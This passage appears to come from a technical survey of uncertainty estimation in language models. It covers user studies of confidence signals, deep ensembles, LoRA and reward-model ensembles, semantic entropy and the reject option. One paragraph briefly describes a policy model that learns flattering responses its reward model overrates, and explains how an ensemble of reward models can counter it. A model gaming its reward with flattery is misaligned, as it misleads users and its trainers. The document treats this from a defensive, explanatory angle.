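Calibrated confidence helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), people judged a language model's answers to 40 questions. Wording such as "I am not sure the answer is A" strongly influenced how confident they were in the answers. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people had difficulty noticing when an AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and that the miscalibration led them to rely on the AI at the wrong times.

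Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *When Should I Trust This?*, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right in some versions and wrong in others, and most versions included a confidence signal, such as a "high" or "low" label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or cautious wording.

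People rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount, so neither the signal nor the answer's correctness influenced people much. People trusted the chatbot least when it showed a percentage and most when it showed a simple label. This seems to conflict with the warning in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) that users may put too much trust in a precise number.

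When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, differences between the types of signal disappeared. This doesn't count much against the signals, since nobody needs a confidence estimate once they know the truth. Average trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence signal (0.57 points on the five-point scale) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41), perhaps partly because they had started with more trust. The participants rated a single screenshot and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show what people do when a wrong answer has consequences for them.

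Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 AI users. Of these, 79% said that for health advice it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, but asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. In interviews, eight other users did not even agree on what a chatbot's stated confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

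## Deep ensembles and their cheaper substitutes

Token probabilities and stated confidence both come from a single model, so both can be high when that model has learned something false. Training several models for the same task and comparing their answers gives a different kind of evidence.

### Training the same network several times

The standard method is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Calculating that distribution exactly is infeasible for a network of useful size, and the approximations require major changes to training.

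A deep ensemble requires hardly any. Developers train the same network design five times on the same data, starting each copy from different random weights and shuffling the examples differently. Each copy minimises a proper scoring rule such as the log loss. For a new input x, the ensemble averages the probabilities of its M members:

p(y | x) = (p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)) / M.

Random starting points are enough to make the copies differ because many different settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. The copies have to agree on inputs like those in the data, but little forces them to agree elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each copy its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, as is common with other kinds of model. This made the results worse. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each copy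 had less to learn from.

Their ensembles were at least as well calibrated as the approximate Bayesian networks, and they were less confident on inputs from unfamiliar sources. Balaji Lakshminarayanan later worked on the distance scores described earlier.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Researchers usually measure the uncertainty of a forecast by its entropy,

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K),

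which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged forecast splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

The disagreement term is zero when all members make the same forecast. The table shows three two-member ensembles forecasting a question with two possible answers.

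| Forecasts of the two members | Averaged forecast | Total | Average member | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two ensembles make the same averaged forecast, so a person who sees only "50%" can't tell them apart. Researchers usually interpret the members' own entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic. More training data should help in the first case, where each member has settled on a different answer, but it would do nothing in the second if the question really is a coin toss.

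The third row shows the method's main weakness. When two members make the same mistake, they agree perfectly, and the ensemble is as confident as either of them alone.

### Ensembles on distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, including Lakshminarayanan, tested whether methods that look good on familiar data still work after a distribution shift. They cite the 2016 safety agenda on the need for robustness to such shifts. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could measure calibration at every level.

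The methods had similarly low calibration errors on undistorted or slightly distorted photographs. As the distortion grew, ensembles of ten networks had the best accuracy and the lowest calibration error, while the error of temperature scaling rose sharply. Temperature scaling was still much better than no correction, but usually worse than ensembles. As with language models, a temperature fitted on easy inputs did not suit harder ones.

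The ensembles did not always perform best. On handwritten digits that had been rotated or moved sideways, a Bayesian method was the least accurate on ordinary images but clearly the best under large shifts. When classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were shown images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the most evenly spread predictions. A single temperature can therefore make a classifier suitably uncertain about unfamiliar images and still fail on distorted versions of familiar ones.

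An ensemble needed less compute than ten networks would require, because five members provided most of the benefit. Ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better.

### Whether one larger network would do

An ensemble of five networks uses five times the computation of one, and a developer could use that computation for a single larger network instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued that the larger network can provide the same benefits, though they did not dispute that an ensemble outperforms its own members.

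Their first argument is that disagreement between members adds little to the members' average uncertainty as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Members do disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but each member is also less certain about them. The researchers therefore compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the average member was equally uncertain. In ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, disagreement was then almost the same for both kinds of image. Any remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

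Their second argument is that disagreement among an ensemble's members measures how much averaging helps on a particular image, and that a larger network helps on mostly the same images. Under the Brier score, summed over classes, an ensemble's improvement on its average member equals the variance of the members' forecasts. If two members forecast 90/10 and 10/90, the average member scores 0.82 and the ensemble 0.50, whichever answer is right, and the variance is 0.32. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of small networks with one wider network of almost equal performance, and the gains on individual CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.81. With a different small network, the correlation was 0.62.

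Ovadia and colleagues had also tried a larger network, with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer), and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or large shifts. Both results can be right, because Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that matched the ensemble on familiar data. They found that performance on familiar data largely determines performance on shifted data, for both ensembles and single networks. A larger network that does no better on familiar data would then do no better under shift.

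### Why disagreement fades

Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that larger networks also make ensembles less informative. He starts with ensembles of ensembles. Suppose a training procedure produces a 90/10 forecast half the time and a 10/90 forecast the other half. Across many single networks, the disagreement is 0.368 nats. If the networks are averaged in random pairs, half of the pairs forecast 50/50 and the disagreement between pairs drops to 0.184 nats. With very large groups, every group forecasts 50/50 and the disagreement between groups vanishes. This looks like the coin toss in the second row of the table, although every underlying network is confident and half of them are wrong.

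Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into fewer, larger groups, the disagreement between groups on images of house numbers collapsed, and the AUROC for detecting those images by disagreement slowly fell.

Kirsch then proposed that a wide network works like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many internal parts. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also selected ten different subsets of one wide network's weights and treated them as an ensemble, which recovered most of the missing disagreement. He calls the explanation a hypothesis, since other causes could produce the same results.

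Detection can improve even when disagreement shrinks. For the digit classifiers, the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly with width, even though the scores shrank. The collapse matters more when someone uses the size of the disagreement itself, for example to decide whether to collect more data.

### Dropout and adapters

Training one large language model from scratch is very expensive, and training five would cost five times as much, so most work on language models uses substitutes. Ensembling itself seemed promising. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles* (2022) compared ensemble disagreement with a single model's likelihood on string puzzles, arithmetic and question answering, as the inputs became less like the training data. Disagreement was the better predictor of uncertainty.

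The oldest substitute is dropout at test time. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch every unit back on after training, but if they keep dropping units at random and run the same input several times, they get several slightly different predictions from one trained network. In the 2016 experiments, deep ensembles did as well as this method or significantly better.

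Another substitute uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way of fine-tuning. Developers freeze a model's weight matrix W and train only a small addition to it,

new weights = W + (α/r) · B · A,

where α is a fixed scaling factor, B has r columns and A has r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r = 8, the two small matrices contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Such an addition is called an adapter. In a LoRA ensemble, several separately trained adapters share one frozen model, so each extra member needs little storage. Every member still has to process each question.

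*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained a single adapter by fitting a probability distribution over the entries of A and B. To answer a question, the system draws a few versions of the adapter, runs each one and averages the predictions. The table compares the method's resource use with that of one ordinary adapter.

| Method | Peak training memory | Training time | Time per answer |
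|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of three | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Dropout, four runs | about 1 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Three saved copies from one training run | about 1 | about 1 | about 3 |
| Bayesian LoRA | 1.003 | 1.23 | 1.5 with two draws, 2.8 with four |

The largest saving is in memory, though developers could also limit the memory an ordinary ensemble needs by training its members one after another. The saving when answering is small, because four draws take almost as much computation as three separate members.

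The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school science questions and tested it on questions from the same source and from three professional or academic subjects. The next table gives ECE in percent.

| Method | Same source | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Dropout | 8.8 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| Saved copies from one run | 4.7 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
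| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Bayesian LoRA | 5.7 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Bayesian LoRA did best on law and health. Another Bayesian method, which estimates the spread of the weights after training, did better on the familiar questions (3.5%) and on engineering (12.8%). Dropout barely helped anywhere. Temperature scaling beat dropout and the saved copies on all three unfamiliar subjects, the reverse of what Ovadia and colleagues found on distorted images. The comparison left out ensembles of independently trained members, so it does not show that a full ensemble would also lose.

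Adapters in an ensemble can also learn to differ on purpose. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train several adapters together with the loss

−(1/α) · log(average over adapters of pᵅ),

where p is the probability that an adapter gives to the desired response. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the adapters may specialise, and it has nothing to do with LoRA's scaling factor. When α is close to 0, the loss judges each adapter separately. When α is 1, it judges only their averaged forecast.

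Suppose two training examples conflict. A generalist adapter gives each desired response a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives 0.9 on the first example and 0.01 on the second, and another does the reverse. Each specialist alone has a much higher log loss than the generalist, because log loss heavily penalises the 0.01. But the specialists' average probability is 0.455 on both examples, so their joint loss is lower than the generalist's. Disagreement in such an ensemble can indicate that the training data conflict on a question.

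### Ensembles of reward models

Disagreement can also expose mistakes in the reward models used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model may produce responses that its reward model overrates, and further training then makes them more common. An ensemble of reward models offers some protection, since a flaw in one may be absent from another.

Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 6, 7 and 6, and a flattering one 9, 9 and 2. The flattering answer has the higher average, at 6.7 against 6.3. If developers use the lowest score instead, the honest answer ranks higher, with 6 against 2. A milder rule subtracts a penalty from the average in proportion to how much the models disagree.

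Either rule works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If the human raters preferred long answers, every reward model trained on their ratings will tend to score long answers too high, and the ensemble will agree on the wrong score. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model also inherit the same gaps in knowledge.

### What the members of an ensemble share

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) measures how much of a language model's error an ensemble can reveal. It splits the log loss on the next token into a part that is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the model's own error. If the model is calibrated, this error equals its epistemic uncertainty. Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models, and recalibrating 45 public models lowered their loss by less than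 0.34%.

They then split the model's error by comparing the ensemble with its members:

visible error = average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble,

invisible error = loss of the ensemble − unavoidable loss.

Suppose the next token is equally likely to be A or B, so the unavoidable loss is 0.69 nats. An ensemble member that gives A a 90% probability has an average loss of 1.20, which is 0.51 more than necessary. If the other member gives A 10%, the ensemble's averaged forecast is 50/50 and its loss is 0.69, so all of each member's excess loss shows up as disagreement between them. If the other member also gives A 90%, the ensemble's loss is still 1.20, and none of the excess shows up as disagreement.

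When an ensemble's members are wrong about the odds, the usual split into member entropy and disagreement still counts their entropy as aleatoric. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore argue that disagreement measures only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

They made 72 comparisons among public models and also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. In most of the public families, the members differed only in their random starts. For Qwen, they paired a Qwen 2.5 model with a Qwen 3 model of similar size. The test text came from an August 2026 web crawl, which the older models could not have trained on.

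Both kinds of error shrank roughly as a power of the number of parameters N, visible error as N^−γ and invisible error as N^−α. In every family α was larger than γ, so invisible error shrank faster. The last two columns, calculated from the exponents, give the share of each error that remains when a model becomes ten times larger.

| Family | γ (visible) | α (invisible) | Visible error left | Invisible error left |
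|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 58% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

The paper gives two values of γ for a sixth family, Pythia (0.138 and 0.200), but both are below its α of 0.285.

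Kirsch's finding that disagreement shrinks with size therefore holds for language models as well, but the error that all members share shrinks faster. If 20% of a Qwen model's error is visible as disagreement, the exponents above imply that about 26% would be visible at ten times the size. An ensemble of the larger models would disagree less often, but its disagreement would account for a larger share of the remaining error.

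The size of this increase is uncertain because nobody knows the unavoidable loss of web text exactly, and under some estimates the visible share grows only slowly. The researchers also found support for the trend in a separate check, where they used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth to estimate the error on each passage. Among the larger public models, disagreement ranked passages by this error better than a single model's entropy did.

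Disagreement changed little with more training data after an early phase, or with longer preceding text. It was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs.

The scaling results support the objection of Abe and colleagues at the sizes tested, since most of the ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model with the same budget. But the gap generally narrowed as models grew, and ensembles had a lower loss on some specialised text. If both scaling laws continue to hold, ensembles will eventually have a lower loss on ordinary text too, though the study had no ensembles of the largest models to test this extrapolation.

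### Late branching and LoRA

Developers can save most of the cost of an ensemble by training one model part of the way, then copying it and continuing each copy with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character-level models. If the copies share the first b units of a training run of length T, the share of disagreement they lose compared with fully independent models is about

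0.857 · (b/T)^0.445.

Copies of a model that share the first tenth of training lose about 31% of their disagreement, and copies that share the first half lose about 63%. By extrapolation, copies that train separately for only the last tenth would lose about 82%. This helps explain why saved copies from a single training run did so little to improve calibration on unfamiliar subjects in the Bayesian LoRA experiments.

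LoRA ensembles branch late and can then change only a small part of the model. When pairs of adapters started from a model that had completed 62.5% of its training, they disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs of full copies from the same point. By the formula, the full copies had already lost about 70% of the disagreement between independent models, so the adapters would keep only about 8% to 15% of it. Larger adapters disagreed more, but even very large ones disagreed less than half as much as the full copies.

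Agreement within a LoRA ensemble is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. If the frozen model learned a false date during pretraining, every adapter starts with that date, and a typical fine-tuning set does not correct it. Disagreement is still informative about what the fine-tuning data leave open, such as how to apply a new labelling rule to a borderline case. The same limit applies to Bayesian LoRA, which also varies only the adapter, and to reward models built from one pretrained model. The memory figure of 1.003 comes with a narrower measure of uncertainty than an independent ensemble provides.

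Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that other researchers reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. Those researchers compared the ensembles with other fine-tuned versions of the same model, so their baseline shared the pretraining errors. The branching results come from small models, so the exact percentages may differ for large ones.

Adding a reward for disagreement to the training loss made the ensemble members disagree more, but it also made each member worse, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

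### Models from different vendors

Several companies have already trained independent models of similar size, and anyone can treat these as an ensemble. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) does this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and cites deep ensembles and test-time dropout as the work it builds on. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models.

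A second program scores how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. For the model whose answer is in question, the researchers calculate

own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers,

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the ensemble,

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong year every time someone asks when a bridge opened. The variation among its answers is 0, so any method that only samples that model repeatedly would rate the answer as certain. If the other models name different years, and the average similarity between its answer and theirs is 0.3, the total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from cross-model disagreement.

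The experiments support this. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model's own samples, the wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than the right ones. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty predicted errors better than within-model variation on all ten tasks, with the same number of sampled answers. AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts and by 0.13 on translation from German.

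The researchers also tested two larger closed models, both since replaced, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. For GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still not much better than guessing.

Cross-model disagreement on its own was often a worse guide than a model's own variation, for example on trivia, but the sum of the two did better than either. It worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Where the models were good at different questions, the others' wrong answers made a right answer look doubtful. It was also weak on summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot.

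Models from different vendors avoid the problem of late branching because they share no weights, but they learn from much of the same public text. Comparing five such models brought small gains on a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the many acceptable ways of answering such questions. Errors that all five models learned from the same sources would also keep the gains small, and comparing the models would not reveal those errors.

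## Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A developer with only one model can get several answers to compare by asking it the same question repeatedly. If the model has no settled answer, its responses tend to differ, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy measures this variation.

### The algorithm

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method. The system samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that each follows logically from the other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes the comparison. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris". An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. The system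 then computes

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups c of p(c) · log p(c)),

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, p(c) is simply the share of sampled answers in the group.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1931 seven times, 1932 twice and 1937 once. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. It would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers were different years, and zero if all ten were 1931, even if the bridge opened in 1937.

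Grouping answers by meaning deals with the rewording problem described in the section on token probabilities. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with 50% probability, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy over these texts is 0.94, the same as if the answers were "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with those probabilities. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

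Kuhn and colleagues link their work to the older field by citing deep ensembles and both of the safety agendas described in the first section. One of them, Yarin Gal, had earlier helped develop dropout at test time. The team sampled a single model because training several large ones is usually too expensive.

### Results in 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models, on trivia questions and questions about a passage in the prompt, with about 8,000 of each. On trivia, the largest model's ten answers per question fell into an average of 3.9 groups when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on the passage questions, while the number of groups alone gave 0.79 and 0.66. Semantic entropy also predicted errors better than entropy without grouping and P(True), the probability a model assigns to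 its own answer being true.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is more specific about what the method can detect. The method targets confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that another random draw could have produced a different one. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes errors that a model learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions.

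The experiments used six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The classifier got worse on questions unlike its training data. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples.

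The grouping step can go wrong. Llama 2 generated "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

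### Reducing the cost

Sampling five to ten answers to a question takes roughly five to ten times the compute of generating one. The simplest way to reduce this is to sample fewer answers, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer on average for the same performance. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Throw Away Your Beams*, note that random sampling is wasteful on short answers because it often returns duplicates and the score changes from run to run. They instead use beam search, which looks for the most probable texts.

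Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, almost eliminated the extra computation. They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions and labelled each question "high" or "low". They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states of a single answer. The probe needs sampled answers only during training and never needs an answer key. It worked almost as well on hidden states from the end of the question, so a system could decline to answer before producing any text.

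To check that the probe was detecting uncertainty, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia prompt. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on prompts with passages.

On new kinds of questions, these probes predicted wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by about 2 to 11 AUROC points depending on the model. On familiar questions, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well. Neither matched full sampling.

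But sampling several answers may not be worth the extra computation. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli et al., 2024), a study from Apple, compared methods across six datasets, six models and two prompt styles. In more than 65% of these settings, methods that sample several answers improved AUROC by at most 0.02 over methods that use only one. Sampling had a clear advantage only on questions that test factual knowledge, and a simple combination of single-answer signals matched or beat the best existing methods.

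Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, report a similar result even on factual questions. They discard a model's least certain answers first and measure how much the quality of the rest improves, on a scale where 0 means no better than discarding at random and 1 means perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589, entropy without grouping 0.587, and the probability of a single answer 0.580. The large gain from grouping in the Nature paper may partly reflect its prompts, which asked for full sentences and so left more room for rewording.

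### The same wrong answer every time

Semantic entropy can't flag a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a model's most likely answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They tested how well several methods separated self-consistent errors, and separately other errors, from right answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

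| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer's token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy was no better than guessing, or only slightly better, at detecting repeated errors. It is close to zero for these errors almost by definition, while some right answers vary across samples and so have higher entropy. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones.

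The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied across samples became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

The probe's results suggest that hidden states carry some information that the sampled answers lack. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maths question on which a small Qwen model's samples agree on a wrong answer, although its hidden state looks uncertain. *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes the problem to the probabilities, which measure only how likely an answer is relative to the model's other answers. It proposes a score that uses logits instead, similar to the energy score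 for classifiers.

A second model often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one, which helps explain why the cross-vendor comparison by Hamidieh and colleagues catches confident errors.

### Several right answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. A model asked to name a desert animal may say "camel", "scorpion" and "fennec fox" in three samples.

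Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that on such questions entropy reveals nothing about a model's ignorance. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p\*:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

The aleatoric part is H(p\*), the entropy of the true answers. The epistemic part is KL(p\*‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to correct answers.

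If a question has only one right answer, H(p\*) is zero, and the epistemic part is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees that the model doesn't know the answer, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much of it to the right answer. Low entropy probably means the model knows the answer, as long as it is rarely both confident and wrong.

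When a question has several right answers, both inferences fail. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution of answers a model might give, there is a possible truth under which the model is perfectly informed and another under which it is badly wrong. A calculation that uses only the model's distribution therefore cannot measure the model's ignorance without some information about how ambiguous the question is.

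For example, one question in Tomov and colleagues' data asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle", the three things a fire needs. Suppose a model answers fuel 36% of the time, heat 35% and oxygen 29%. Its semantic entropy is 1.09, but its ignorance is zero because these are the true proportions in the data. Now suppose a model splits its answers in the same proportions among three possible birthplaces of an actress, and gives the correct one 29% of the time. The entropy is again 1.09, but the ignorance is −log 0.29, or 1.24.

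Ensembles have the same weakness. If three models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle and each puts all its probability on a different one, their disagreement is as large as possible, although all three answers are correct.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553). They estimated the true proportions by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover three model families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and the ensemble combines the three families.

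| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The theorem is sound, but the experiments depend on a strict definition of ignorance. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, yet it counts as extremely ignorant because it assigns no probability to heat or fuel. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach Wikipedia's proportions as their training data grow.

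Goloburda and colleagues avoided this issue by asking only whether each answer was acceptable. They wrote 539 questions in three versions, one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. Semantic entropy's score fell substantially, from 0.589 on the first version to 0.429 on the second, but the method was still much better than discarding answers at random.

The vague questions caused the opposite problem. Models almost never asked for clarification and often answered one reading consistently, so these answers got lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444.

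### Whether sampling replaces an ensemble

Repeatedly sampling one model estimates that model's own entropy but not the disagreement between models that an ensemble would also measure. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as the aleatoric part of an ensemble's total uncertainty. With the 90/10 and 10/90 forecasts from the previous section, sampling either model would give an entropy of about 0.325 and miss the disagreement of 0.368.

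Calling semantic entropy "aleatoric" is misleading, though, because it can also reflect missing knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a calibrated model's average entropy is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. A calibrated model that hasn't learned a person's birthday has to spread its probability over many dates, although the birthday itself isn't random. This is why semantic entropy detects confabulations, but it doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

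The method therefore also depends on calibration, which post-training tends to damage. Tomov and colleagues' results on TriviaQA are partly consistent with this. Semantic entropy scored lower on the instruction-tuned version than on the base version for Gemma 3 12B (0.76 versus 0.91) and Qwen2.5 14B (0.73 versus 0.87), but higher for Llama 3.1 8B (0.84 versus 0.80).

In 2026, researchers still use semantic entropy as a standard baseline, but other methods often do better. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming with models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. Two other sampling methods did best overall. They score how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting answers into groups. A graded score could treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as partly the same answer.

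## The reject option in classification

All the scores described so far can rank a model's answers from most to least trustworthy. To act on them, a system needs a threshold below which it declines to answer and, for example, passes the question to a person. Allowing a system to decline is known as the reject option, or selective classification, and its theory dates from the 1950s.

### Chow's rule

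Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of them too damaged to identify. The rule that now carries Chow's name comes from a second paper in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, then

average cost of answering = 1 − p, and cost of declining = c,

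so answering is cheaper when p > 1 − c.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier should answer only if p is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, but it changes if the stated confidence falls on the wrong side of 0.8. An overconfident classifier that reports 90% and is right 60% of the time answers at an average cost of 0.4, when declining would have cost 0.2. Under Chow's rule, temperature scaling can therefore change which questions a classifier answers. The same arithmetic applies to penalties for wrong answers in tests of language models, which the next section covers.

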